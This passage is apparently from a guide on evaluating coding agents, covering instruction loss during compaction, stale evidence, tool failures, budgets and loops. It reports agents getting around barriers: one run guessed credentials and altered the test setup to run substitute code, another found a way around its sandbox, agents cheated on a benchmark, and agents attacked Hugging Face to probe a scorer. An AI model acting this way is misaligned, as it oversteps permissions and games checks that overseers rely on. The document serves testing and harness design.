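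Catching these failures during the run is hard. Zhao and colleagues showed Claude Sonnet 4.6 the opening portions of 600 runs and asked whether each run was already unrecoverable. When it flagged a run, it was right 82% of the time. But it caught only 18.2% of the unrecoverable runs when given just the task's name, and 28.8% when also given the main requirements. For runs in which the agent had neglected a requirement, adding the requirements raised detection from 3% to 22%. Reviewers should therefore have the original request alongside the trajectory, since the agent's behaviour may look sensible without it.

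The models in this study date from 2025 and include GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their pass rates ranged from 19% to 45%, and current models would probably do much better on the same tasks. The causes may also have changed, for example if newer models lack knowledge less often. Researchers can still use the three-point method on newer agents, although labeling takes a lot of human work.

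### Instructions lost in a long session

An agent can understand an instruction at first and break it hours later. Sometimes the instruction is still in the prompt, buried under thousands of lines of output, and the agent overlooks it. At other times compaction has removed it. A tester can tell these cases apart by checking whether the instruction was still in the prompt just before the violation.

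*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measured what compaction removes. In ProgramBench, one of its benchmarks, an agent must rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. The request forbids copying the original, using the internet, and submitting a program that derives from or wraps the original. The researchers ran the agents in OpenCode, an open-source harness, and checked whether each compaction summary included these three rules.

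On average, about one of the three rules was missing from the first summary and about two from the tenth. The losses accumulate because the agent writes each new summary from the previous one. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped an average of 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 dropped 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73. The agents dropped rules even though the summary prompt told them to include constraints that should persist.

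Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real sessions between developers and Claude Code, containing 269 instructions from before a compaction. The next summary omitted 19% of them overall, or 24.5% according to a second AI judge. The losses were very uneven:

| Type of instruction | Missing from the next summary |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to work | 35.9% |
| What to leave alone | 36.8% |

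In the empty-search request, "return 0" describes what to build, so it would probably be kept. The instructions to leave non-empty searches alone and to ask before changing the contract are about six times as likely to be lost. Salle and colleagues suggest that the agent keeps what it needs to continue the task, even if continuing correctly requires more. The agent can also reread its progress in the project's files, but an instruction from the conversation may not be recorded anywhere else.

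The loss can easily go undetected in benchmark scores. Varying the point at which the harness compacted the conversation from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens made no clear difference to task performance for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. On one benchmark, PaperBench, GPT-5.3-Codex scored about 0.60 with later compaction but 0.38 with the earliest.

An agent doesn't necessarily break a rule that is missing from its compaction summary. On ProgramBench, agents that cheated had started before the first compaction, so losing rules in compaction can't explain why they began. Testers should count both the instructions missing from each summary and the violations that follow. They can also plant a harmless instruction early in a long task, such as "do not edit the changelog", and check whether the agent still obeys it after several compactions.

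After a compaction, the good response is to go back to the original request or, if it is no longer available, ask the developer. A harness can make this easier by keeping the original task word for word beside the summary, a design that *AutoCompact* (2026) describes. That would preserve the three ProgramBench rules, but not an instruction that the developer adds halfway through. A harness can also check its own summaries, but among the coding agents that *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) compares, only Google's Gemini CLI does.

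### Evidence that has gone out of date

When an agent keeps the whole conversation, some of it becomes out of date. A colleague changes a file, a login expires, or the developer revises the goal, but the agent keeps working from what it read earlier.

*SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests this by running an agent to a scheduled point in a task, saving its conversation and files, and continuing twice from that saved state. Nothing changes in the "Clean" continuation, while the "Shifted" one introduces a change relevant to the task, such as a collaborator's edit or a new requirement. The benchmark has 120 scenarios covering 12 types of change, and it introduces each change at nine points, which gives 1,080 pairs of continuations for each agent.

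All 17 agents did worse after the change. GPT-6 Astra had the highest success rate in both conditions, but fell from 67.35% to 24.79%.

| Agent's model | Clean | Shifted | Paired success | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.35% | 24.79% | 20.34% | 30.20% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62.01% | 18.33% | 16.88% | 26.02% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.22% | 12.56% | 11.30% | 23.94% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 20.50% | 7.97% | 7.10% | 34.63% |

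Paired success is the share of pairs in which both continuations succeed. (An agent also gets credit if it had verifiably finished the task before the change was due.) Retention is the share of Clean successes that also succeed after the change:

retention = pairs in which both succeed / pairs in which Clean succeeds

Astra's retention is 20.34 / 67.35, or about 30%. Kimi-K2.6 has the highest retention of all 17 agents but solves few tasks in either condition, so retention, like the fault ratio, needs to be read alongside its baseline.

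Every agent scored zero on paired success for two types of change. In one, a tool or login session changes and the agent's earlier calls stop working. In the other, the code stays the same but the agent's source of evidence about the task starts returning an old result. The agent has to notice this, switch to the current source and get a new result before it edits the code or accepts the work as finished.

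GPT-5.6 Sol came close to succeeding in one of the stale-evidence cases. It switched the source back to current results but edited the code without requesting a current result. The edit was correct and the task test passed, but the agent had no up-to-date evidence for its decision. In another case, it never switched the source back.

These zeros may not be due to the change itself, because paired success is also zero when the Clean continuation fails. The Clean continuation failed in all four detailed cases that Huang and colleagues publish for these two types of change, so those cases can't show that the change caused the failure. The tasks are possible, since a reference solution completes every scenario with the tools available to the agent, but some depend on unusual controls for switching evidence sources. An agent might do better with a familiar problem, such as an old test report.

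Astra's paired success was 20 percentage points lower when a change came late in the schedule than when it came early, and Claude Fable 5.1's was 15 points lower. For some weaker agents, it was slightly higher when the change came late.

Huang and colleagues also tried helping five of the agents by announcing the change, showing them the current state, and then removing the conversation from before the change. Together these steps raised paired success by 6 to 9 percentage points, to between 11% and 18%. Removing the old conversation gave the largest gain for four of the five agents, which suggests that outdated history can mislead an agent even when it also has the correct information. A harness should therefore discard old observations more readily than old instructions, although Salle and colleagues found that summaries often drop the instructions.

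### Whether strict scoring exaggerates the drop

In *SWE-Shift*, an agent must pass every applicable check to succeed, and the Shifted continuation has more checks. In both continuations, the checks cover the task, the preservation of existing work, forbidden side effects and the token budget, among other things. The Shifted continuation can also require the agent to take recovery steps in the right order and to inspect the current state before its first edit and again after its last.

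Adding checks lowers a score even if the agent is no worse at any one of them. An agent with an independent 90% chance of passing each check would pass all five checks 59% of the time, but all seven only 48% of the time. Part of the measured drop could therefore come from the scoring. The main results don't include a Shifted score for the task tests alone.

The 24 detailed cases for GPT-5.6 Sol give a rough idea of how much this matters. The model failed the Shifted continuation in 20 of them but passed the task check in 9 of those 20. It also passed the task check in 5 of the 7 cases where it succeeded in the Clean continuation and failed in the Shifted one. The 24 cases aren't a random sample, and Huang and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol itself to build and audit them.

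Some of these extra failures are serious. In one case, a collaborator had added a function to control when the program may combine database changes. The agent used the function at first, then deleted it. Most developers would be glad that a check caught this, because all 39 original tests still passed. In another case, the agent made the correct fix but also edited a test file outside the permitted scope. Many developers would forgive that, but the headline score counts both cases as complete failures.

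Chance also explains some of the lost successes, since some would have failed in a second Clean continuation too, but it is unlikely to explain all of them. If the two attempts were independent and had the same chance of success from each saved state, Astra's expected retention would be at least 67%, its overall Clean success rate. The measured retention was 30%.

The drop is therefore probably real, but 43 points is best read as the effect of a change under a strict definition of success. Adding a second Clean continuation and reporting each check separately could make the results of a similar test easier to interpret.

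## When tools fail or access is blocked

Unlike many misread tasks, a failed tool usually produces an error message, so the agent soon learns that something is wrong. It is harder for the agent to decide whether to try again, find another way or ask for help.

Suppose the agent tries to edit the search module to fix the empty-search bug and gets the message "Permission denied". It should first find the cause, for example by checking who owns the file. It should then try any remedy that its permissions and instructions allow, such as correcting the settings on a file it created itself. If that fails, it should finish and save whatever work it can, then say what help it needs.

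Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, sort faults into four types according to what the agent can still do.

| Fault | Example with the empty-search bug | Good response | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary fault | The test runner times out once | Retry, then carry on | Giving up at the first error |
| Blocked verification | The agent can edit the code but cannot read the tests | Save the fix and say it is untested | Abandoning a useful fix, or claiming that it passed |
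| Persistent barrier | Only an administrator can make the search module writable | Stop and ask for access | Trying to break through |
| Defect already absent | Empty searches already print no results and return 0 | Check this, report it and change nothing | Finding something else to "fix" |

The error message alone may not reveal the type of problem. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, broke tools on purpose while four agents worked on data tasks. In one test, the agents could not read a file until they changed its permissions. When the researchers allowed that repair, DeepSeek-V4's success rate rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, though the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B reached only 4.2%. An agent that asks for help after every "Permission denied" would therefore interrupt people over problems it could solve. But changing the permissions would have been a violation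 if the developer had forbidden it, so the agent also has to know which changes it is allowed to make.

### How many times to retry

Retrying makes sense only while the fault might be temporary. Let s be the chance that a fault is persistent when the first error appears, and r the chance that one retry clears a temporary fault. If retries are independent, then after n failed retries:

chance that the fault is persistent = s / (s + (1 − s) × (1 − r)ⁿ)

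Suppose there is a 50% chance (s) that retrying can't fix a failure, and a 50% chance (r) that each retry works if the failure is temporary. The chance that retrying can't fix it rises to 67% after one failed retry and 80% after two. The chance that the next retry will work falls from 25% at the start to 10% after two failed retries. If the error names a read-only filesystem, s is close to 100% from the start, so even one retry is probably a waste.

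Kaynar and colleagues gave similar rules to a second model that supervised their agents. After a timeout or a locked database, the agent should retry once or twice, then switch to another method or report the problem. It should not retry when access is denied. If a file is missing, the agent should look for the correct name. If data comes back damaged or incomplete, it should retry once and then treat the data as unavailable. The researchers tested the supervisor as a whole, so they can't tell how much each rule contributed.

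A retry can also do damage if the original command partly worked. Reading a file twice is harmless, but running a database update twice may apply it twice. Chen and colleagues built a harness that accounts for this by automatically repeating only a few harmless queries, at most twice, with waits of one and two seconds. After any other failed command, it checks whether the environment is responding and lets the agent decide what to do next.

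This harness did not significantly improve task success. Agents without automatic retries already recovered in all 102 runs where the sandbox (the isolated environment that runs the agent's commands) failed briefly, though longer faults are harder to recover from.

### How ImpasseBench fixes the point of sufficient evidence

Chen and colleagues built ImpasseBench to test whether coding agents choose the right response. Its 102 repair tasks come from ten Python projects, and each can be solved when no fault is introduced. The researchers ran the tasks both without faults and with twelve faults. Two of the faults apply to only some tasks, a missing software package to 33 and a damaged Python installation to 56.

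Six of the twelve faults are persistent barriers:

- a read-only filesystem
- a full disk
- source code that the agent cannot read
- source code that it cannot change
- a missing package
- a sandbox that stops working early in the run

Three faults block verification: unreadable tests, a damaged installation, and a sandbox that fails after the agent has edited the code. Two other faults are temporary, with a Git command failing once in one and the sandbox failing twice in the other. In the last condition, someone has already fixed the bug.

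Eight models attempted every combination with a basic set of tools and again with an added tool for requesting help, for a total of 19,371 runs. The limit of 80 steps per run was enough for normal work, since 98.5% of runs with no fault or a temporary one finished in time. Even with only the basic tools, an agent could end a run honestly by submitting its work marked as unverified and explaining why.

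An agent reaches sufficient evidence when its own tool output has shown what kind of fault it faces. For each fault, the researchers wrote a card, hidden from the agent, that lists the required observations. A rule-based program compares the card with the agent's commands and their output. It marks the first step at which the agent has seen enough failures, seen their cause, and tried any recovery the card requires.

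| Fault | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| Read-only filesystem | An error that identifies it |
| Source that only an administrator can change | A denied edit, plus either the file's ownership or a refused attempt to change its permissions |
| Missing package | A failed import that names the package, and a failed attempt to install it |
| Lost sandbox | Three connection errors in a row |
| Bug already absent | A successful run of the relevant code before the first edit |

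Over-persistence means that an agent keeps working after it has sufficient evidence that only outside help can restore progress. Premature handoff means that it gives up before making a reasonable attempt to diagnose the fault and recover. A step limit alone could not distinguish these mistakes, because ten steps may be too many for one fault and too few for another.

The thresholds are partly arbitrary. The threshold for the lost sandbox is three errors because the temporary version returns the same error twice before it recovers, which no agent could know. A real outage might clear on the fourth attempt. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their rules don't prove a repair impossible, and they use the point of sufficient evidence as a reference for judging later actions. An agent that makes two or three more checks past that point has done nothing seriously wrong.

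### One blocked repair

In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash had to fix a bug in sqlparse, a Python library that breaks database queries into their parts. The source code folder belonged to root, the administrator account, and the agent didn't have permission to change it.

The agent saw the first sign of the fault at step 12. By step 13 it had enough evidence, having seen a denied edit and confirmed that it lacked the authority to change the folder. It should then have asked someone to grant access. (The paper's opening illustration says the agent had enough evidence at step 5, but the appendix says step 13, which fits the paper's count of later actions.)

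Instead, it made 67 more tool calls. It retried the edit and worked on a throwaway copy of the code. At step 69 it tried to guess login credentials, and at step 74 it altered the test setup so the tests would run substitute code. The run ended only when it reached the 80-step limit.

In another run of this task, the agent had the tool for requesting help. It had sufficient evidence at step 12 but made 30 more calls before requesting help at step 43. It asked an operator to make the folder writable and said it could resume once that was done. Even in this better run, the agent spent most of its steps on a problem it had already diagnosed.

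### What agents do once they have the evidence

Agents nearly always discovered a persistent barrier. With the basic tools, they found sufficient evidence of one in 98.6% of runs. The next table covers the 4,271 pairs of runs in which the agent found sufficient evidence both with and without the help tool.

| Under persistent barriers | Basic tools | With the help tool |
|---|---|---|
| Mean step at which evidence became sufficient | 7.51 | 7.52 |
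| Mean tool calls after that step | 38.9 | 17.5 |
| Agent ended the run within ten steps | 20.3% | 45.7% |
| Run reached the limit | 34.0% | 6.7% |
| Agent made an unsafe request after the evidence | 3.89% | 0.68% |

The timing of the evidence hardly changed, so the help tool seems to affect what agents do with a diagnosis, not how fast they reach one. But the tool came with an instruction to use it for lasting infrastructure problems, and the comparison can't separate the effects of the two. A developer whose harness has no such tool might get some of the benefit from the instruction alone, but the comparison doesn't show that.

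Agents that persist too long also do so in different ways. After the sandbox stopped working early in the run, 79% of Kimi K2.5's later calls exactly repeated an earlier one, compared with 6% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. A harness that stops agents after several identical commands would catch Kimi but probably miss Haiku, which made slightly more attempts but kept varying them.

Chen and colleagues counted a request as unsafe if the agent tried to guess or read protected credentials, weaken existing tests, or replace the code under test, even if the environment refused the request. Every unsafe request they detected under a persistent barrier came after sufficient evidence. This is partly expected, since an agent has little reason to get around a barrier it has only just met. Still, it would be sensible for harness designers to start watching an agent more closely once there is sufficient evidence.

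With the help tool, agents made an unsafe request after the evidence in 29 runs, down from 166. The runs were also shorter, which gave agents fewer chances to do something unsafe, so the researchers can't tell whether the tool made agents more careful at each step.

### Differences between models

| Model | Clean tasks solved | Reached the limit, basic tools | Reached the limit, help tool | Calls after evidence, basic tools | Requested help when given the tool |
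|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71.6% | 0% | 0% | 11.1 | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 70.6% | 0% | 0% | 10.5 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.6% | 40.5% | 0.5% | 56.2 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 48.8% | 12.2% | 59.5 | 82.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59.8% | 90.4% | 25.8% | 66.0 | 68.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 56.9% | 87.1% | 13.8% | 67.9 | 82.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 51.0% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 21.9 | 49.4% |
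| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 43.1% | 0.6% | 0% | 14.6 | 19.7% |

These figures, except the clean-task scores, are for persistent barriers, and coding skill predicts them poorly. The two strongest models and the two weakest almost never reached the limit, while the four in between often did. With the basic tools, Qwen3-Coder 30B solved the fewest clean tasks but was the most likely to end a blocked run correctly, submitting its work as unverified in 96.5% of runs.

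An agent that stops before the limit can still act unsafely. GPT-5.6 Sol never reached the limit, but it made an unsafe request in 4.1% of its runs with the basic tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which continued for far longer, had about the same rate. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest rate, at 18.0%, and neither Qwen model made any unsafe requests. Testers should therefore count unsafe requests directly rather than infer them from the length of a run.

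The eight models do not include GPT-6 Astra, the most successful agent in *SWE-Shift*. Their exact rates may be a poor guide to how newer agents behave, but testers can reuse the method.

### When asking for help is the wrong answer

Giving agents an easy way to request help can lead them to ask too soon. In ten runs with the help tool, the agent handed off the task during the temporary sandbox fault, which cleared after two failed calls. All ten runs submitted an empty patch and failed the task. Nine used GPT-5.6 Terra, whose success rate under temporary faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%, though that drop could be due to chance.

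Terra gave up and handed off the task in nine of the 15 runs in which its file editor was the first tool to fail, but in none of the 87 in which a shell command failed first. Kimi made the remaining handoff, also after an editor failure. In 14 other runs, these two models continued after an editor failure, and all 14 produced a patch. In ten of those runs, the agent never used the editor again and made its changes through shell commands. So a criterion for recovery should accept another permitted route rather than require the agent to retry the tool that failed.

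The ten early handoffs were about 1.2% of the runs with temporary sandbox faults, while the help tool kept about 27% of the runs with persistent barriers from exhausting their budgets. Temporary sandbox faults would have to be roughly 22 times as common as persistent barriers before early handoffs outnumbered the exhausted budgets the tool prevents, which may be the case in some projects. A team can also ask its agent to try one alternative route before requesting help, which would probably have prevented most of these handoffs.

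For other faults, the help tool made little difference. When the bug was already absent, agents gave the right response in 10.7% of runs without the tool and 11.5% with it. To pass, an agent must report the mismatch and leave the code unchanged, so one that noticed it but added a small precaution would fail. Strict marking can't fully explain the low scores, because with the basic tools, Gemini 3.1 Pro used all its steps in 55% of these runs. Agents with unreadable tests did almost as badly, at 12.1% without the tool and 14.8% with it. Agents seem to find it harder to finish part of a job, or to report that there is no job, than to ask for access.

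### Reminding the agent of what it has seen

Qwen3-Coder 30B rarely requested help even when it could, so Chen and colleagues added a monitor to the harness that detects combinations of evidence, such as a denied edit, root ownership and a refused permission change on the same file. When the monitor finds such a combination, it adds a short reminder to the agent's context, with a partly completed request for help, but the agent remains free to continue.

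A separate experiment tested this on 102 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. If the agent requested help, a script removed the barrier and the agent continued with its remaining steps. Across five persistent barriers, requests for help rose from 16.3% to 42.5% of runs, and the share of tasks solved rose from 7.6% to 21.8%. This is better evidence for asking for help than the main experiment provides, because a request there ended the run.

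More than half of the extra solutions came from a single fault, source code that the agent could not change. In the 102 runs with that fault, requests for help rose from 4 to 79 and solved tasks rose from 2 to 43. Requests barely changed when the sandbox was lost. The monitor sent no reminders in those cases because connection errors alone don't show whether an outage will last. The script also restored access immediately, whereas a busy administrator would take longer.

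The monitor's effect on ordinary work is less certain than the paper's main text suggests. On clean tasks, the success rate fell from 50.3% to 49.0%, and Chen and colleagues conclude that the monitor does not disrupt normal repairs. But the result met neither condition of the stricter standard they had set in advance, which required no drop in the measured rate and good evidence against a true drop of more than 3 percentage points. The sample was too small to rule out a drop of nearly 11 points. Direct harm is unlikely, though, because the monitor sent no reminders during the clean runs.

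### Whether training for completion is to blame

Chen and colleagues attribute over-persistence to training. They argue that coding agents keep trying when they can't finish a task because developers reward them for finishing. This is plausible, but ImpasseBench doesn't test it, because it compares already trained models that differ in many ways besides their training rewards. Both Qwen models specialise in coding and presumably also learned to complete tasks, yet they almost never reached the limit. The help tool and its instruction also prevented most endings at the limit without retraining, so over-persistence depends partly on what the agent is told it may do.

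OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) offers some support. Earlier OpenAI models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but a model trained for very long tasks often kept trying, and once spent an hour finding a way around its sandbox. Persistence evidently can change with how a developer builds a model, but OpenAI doesn't identify which part of the training caused the change, and rewards for completion are only one possible cause.

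The best-known incident that Chen and colleagues cite is a weaker example. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a security evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents that looked for ways to cheat had usually received an impossible task by mistake, but the main motive for the attack seemed to be learning how the automated scorer worked.

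An agent may continue long after it should stop because it is optimizing for a passing score or because it is still trying to do the job. A help tool gives the second kind of agent an acceptable way to end, but the first kind is unlikely to use it if asking for help counts as failure. To test whether training explains this behavior, a developer could train two copies of a model, give only one credit for stopping when justified, and compare how long each continues when a barrier remains.

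### Tools that fail without an error

Every broken tool in ImpasseBench returns an error. Tools can also fail by returning a wrong or incomplete result that looks normal, in which case the agent has no obvious reason to look for a problem.

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, injected one fault into each of a series of multi-step tasks, such as managing files or booking travel. Six models treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number altered by 20% to 60%. The 58.8% overstates how often the models detected the fault, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of comparable trials with no injected fault. Telling the models to check each result made no difference to detection.

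Incomplete data can be more harmful than no data. In one of Kaynar and colleagues' tasks, an agent had to add up revenue, but a faulty tool returned only half the rows. The agent reported $32,000 as the total for all rows, when the correct total was $48,750. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) calls this "silent amplification" because a small gap in a tool's output becomes a serious error when an agent treats the output as complete.

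Across 2,100 runs with a fault, the agents presented a wrong or unsupported answer as fact in 17.3%. The rate rose to 38.3% when the tool returned partial data, but the agents mostly admitted failure when it denied access. To check that the tool's response caused this difference, Kaynar and colleagues kept the failure at the same point in the task and changed only what the tool returned. Agents gave false answers in 35.2% of runs with partial data and 16.0% of runs with an explicit denial.

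When a persistent fault produced a visible error, agents that repeated the failing call three or more times gave false answers in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for those that repeated it once or not at all. Agents that retry have at least detected a problem, which is a reason not to score every repeated call as a mistake, even though too many of them waste the budget.

It is unclear whether more reasoning helps. Kaynar and colleagues found that false answers rose from 17.3% to 25.6% when agents could no longer write out their reasoning before acting. But Kraishan found that reasoning models noticed problems 9.3 percentage points less often than ordinary models from the same family. The results may be compatible, because Kaynar's experiment changed how the same models worked, while Kraishan's compared different models. A tester shouldn't assume that a reasoning model will catch a silent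 fault.

Allowing an agent to say it doesn't know helps once something has alerted it to a problem. In tests by Kaynar and colleagues, an instruction to report unavailable data and never invent values reduced the overall rate of false answers to 13.7%, but it didn't help when the data was partial. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) found the same pattern with research databases. Of 15 public services, 11 gave a plausible answer to at least one mistaken request, for example by ignoring a misspelled filter. When the harness warned the agent about such a result, allowing it to answer "cannot be determined" cut wrong answers from 70.1% to 18.2%. The same permission had no effect without the evidence behind the warning.

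None of these experiments involved repairing software, but coding agents also encounter silent failures. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026), a project's notes gave an outdated command for running the tests. The test program found no tests and returned an error. But the agents had sent its output through a second program that shows only the first or last few lines, so the shell reported whether that program had succeeded instead of the test program's error. In 19 of Claude Sonnet's 40 runs with outdated notes, the first check of the fix ran no tests.

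A shell setting called pipefail makes the whole command fail if any part of it does, and an agent can treat "no tests ran" as a failure. The study recommends both safeguards but did not test them. On four tasks, all 15 of Sonnet's runs produced exactly the same patch, so a reviewer could have discovered the missing check only by reading the trajectory. A tester can easily create this fault by pointing the project's test command at an empty folder, and can then check whether the agent notices before it reports success.

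## When the budget runs out or a person orders a stop

An agent that hits a broken tool can decide when to give up, but it doesn't control every stop. The harness may end a run at a spending limit, or a developer may order the agent to stop. In both cases, a tester should look at the state the agent leaves behind.

Suppose a run on the empty-search bug ends while two tests still fail. The next person needs the edits saved, a note saying they are unfinished, and no command still running in the background. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that a failing agent explain what it finished and why it could not do the rest, suggest what would help, and save enough for someone to resume the work. An agent can do all this only if it prepares before the run ends.

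### Limits the agent can and cannot see

A budget can limit tokens, time, money or steps, and some of these are much easier for an agent to track than others.

| Limit | What uses it up | Whether the agent can track it |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Text the model reads and writes | Poorly, unless the harness reports the count |
| Time | Everything, including slow tests | Yes, if it knows the deadline and can check a clock |
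| Money | Model calls and any paid services | Rarely, because it seldom sees the prices |
| Steps | Calls to tools or to the model | Fairly well, if it knows the limit and can still see its earlier steps |

The harness determines what happens when a run reaches its limit. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Ul Alam et al., 2026) reports that the SWE-agent harness automatically submits whatever edits exist when a run exceeds its dollar budget. The paper's own harness discarded, without testing, any answer that took a run over its token limit. SWE-agent can therefore submit half-finished work, while the paper's harness could throw away a correct fix.

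Nabi and colleagues tested whether telling the agent about its limit helps. They ran Qwen3-Coder 30B on 136 small Python repair tasks, four times per task in each of five conditions. The limit allowed about two attempts.

| Condition | Runs that solved the task | Average tokens per run |
|---|---|---|
| No enforced limit | 73.5% | 10,088 |
| Limit announced but not enforced | 76.5% | 9,281 |
| Limit enforced silently | 53.5% | 630 |
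| Limit enforced, with an unrelated sentence added | 60.7% | 602 |
| Limit enforced and announced | 57.9% | 609 |

Enforcing the limit lowered performance by 20 percentage points. Announcing the limit seemed to recover 4.4 of those points, but a neutral sentence saying that the task was one of a batch recovered 7.2. The difference between the two could be due to chance. A running countdown did no better than a neutral message at each turn. Without the neutral sentence as a comparison, announcing the limit would have appeared to help.

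The limit saved so many tokens mainly because it cut off runs that were making no progress. A quarter of the runs without an enforced limit reached a hidden safety ceiling of 40,000 tokens, and those runs used nearly all the tokens in that condition.

This agent had little use for the information, though, because it could only submit a complete program and learn how many hidden tests passed. It had no project to explore and no partial work to save. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) reports a better result for an agent that worked on SWE-bench Verified through shell commands and could see how many tool calls it had left. With a budget of 50 calls, it solved more tasks than an agent that had a budget of 60 but lacked that information, and it made 9.9% fewer calls.

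The kind of limit may explain the difference. Nabi and colleagues point out that an agent can count its remaining actions exactly but can't reliably estimate its token use. A harness can narrow that gap by reporting after each step how many tokens the step used and how many remain, as in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026). Some of the gain from showing remaining calls could also come from the extra text itself, as it did with the neutral sentence. Both experiments scored solved tasks and spending, so they don't show whether an agent that knows its budget leaves its work in a better state, which is probably the best reason to tell it.

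### When another attempt is worth its cost

An agent that can see its budget still has to decide how to use it. Let p be the chance that the next attempt succeeds, V the value of success and C the cost of the attempt. The agent should continue while:

p × V > C

Suppose a fix for the empty-search bug is worth $12 to the developer and each attempt costs $0.60. At the start there is a 60% chance that the agent can fix the bug at all, and if it can, each attempt works half the time. Each failure lowers the chance that the agent can fix the bug.

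| Failed attempts so far | Chance that the next one works | Expected value | Worth $0.60? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | $3.60 | Yes |
| 1 | 21% | $2.57 | Yes |
| 2 | 14% | $1.64 | Yes |
| 3 | 8% | $0.95 | Yes |
| 4 | 4% | $0.51 | No |

The agent should stop after four failures. The $2.40 already spent shouldn't affect the decision, because stopping won't recover it. The rule accounts for only the next attempt, so it can end a run too soon when a cheap check would make later attempts more likely to work. In that case, the agent should weigh the check and the next attempt together.

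The agent also has to keep enough in reserve to save its work and write a report. With a budget of $2.50, it would have $0.70 left after three failures. If saving and reporting cost $0.40, it should then stop and report, because a fourth attempt, though worth its price, would leave only $0.10. A generous reserve is sensible, since Nabi and colleagues cite earlier findings that the same task can use up to thirty times as many tokens in one run as in another.

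*Steer, Don't Solve* (2026) describes a similar reserve. A second model advises the coding agent, which has 150 steps. After step 100, the harness warns the adviser that unsubmitted work will be lost and tells it to recommend submitting any changes that address the problem. If the agent seems stuck in a loop, the adviser should recommend submitting at once. That makes sense on a benchmark, where an empty answer always fails. In a real project, a stuck agent should save its changes and mark them as unfinished instead.

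Estimating p is the hard part. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded runs to five models and asked them at each turn how much more budget the task would need, or whether success was now impossible. In runs that eventually failed, the models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after 60% of the budget was gone. They usually recognised the failure only in the last fifth of the run.

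Even these late warnings could save money. Lin and colleagues calculated that ending each run at the model's first "impossible" would save 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs but lower the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. This rule would have stopped 62 of Claude Opus 4.7's 169 failed runs and 124 of GPT-5.2 Instant's 215, though GPT-5.2 Instant's false alarm rate was about three times as high. Only one of the four test environments involved coding, and the savings come from replays, not from agents acting on their own estimates.

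More work can also make a finished fix worse. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) examined 414 runs that continued after the agent's own tests had passed. The extra work repaired 3 faulty patches and broke 11 correct ones, so passing its own tests is a good reason for an agent to stop editing. It is weak evidence that the fix is right, though, because another 122 patches were wrong both when the tests passed and when the run ended. A later section covers agents that stop too early, with budget left.

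### Runs that go in circles

Many agents never make this calculation and keep going until something stops them. *Pairing Matters* (Zhao, Poskitt and Lo, 2026) tested three small open-weight models in six harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Of the 1,100 failed runs, 386 (35.1%) looped without progress or ran out of budget, making this the largest of five failure categories. The share varied greatly with both the model and the harness.

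| Share of failed runs that looped or ran out | Qwen3-Coder-Next | GLM-4.7-Flash | Devstral-Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six harnesses | 57% | 30% | 21% |
| SWE-agent | 95% | 35% | 25% |
| AutoCodeRover | 64% | 43% | 11% |

Qwen's share fell to 32% in another harness, OpenHands. It solved 63 tasks there, compared with 22 in SWE-agent, and used 15.6 million tokens per solved task instead of 87.8 million. A team that had tried Qwen only in SWE-agent would probably have blamed the model. The study that found models matter more than harnesses also found that the gap between harnesses was largest for weaker models, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

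The 35.1% includes agents that were still making progress when the budget ended, as well as those that looped. Two Claude models labeled the runs and agreed on 784 of the 1,100, and one of them settled the rest in a further pass. Each combination attempted each task only once, and the researchers adjusted some harness limits during the study. The large differences are therefore more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

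It is tempting to detect loops by their length. For each of the 19 agents that Mehtiyev and Assunção studied, failed runs were longer than successful ones, by between 14% and 112%. But the pattern reverses, as noted earlier, when the comparison is between runs on the same task. On the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't, successful runs averaged 44.0 steps and failed runs 39.6. A tight step limit would therefore also cut off some runs that were about to succeed. (This doesn't show that giving an agent more steps makes it succeed, because the comparison is between different agents.)

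Checking for repeated tool calls is a better way to detect a stuck agent. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a harness that fingerprints each tool call and catches a loop within three repetitions. Its developers added this check after their existing limits proved too coarse to catch agents that kept making identical calls, such as trying to read a file that did not exist.

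An agent that alternates between two edits would escape a check that only compares each call with the one before it. *CANDID* (2026), which concerns agents that operate a computer through its screen, also flags repeated cycles of two to four actions. It then asks the model to confirm that the next action would continue a loop. That second check is useful for coding too, because repetition can be legitimate, as when an agent reruns the same test command after each change to the code.

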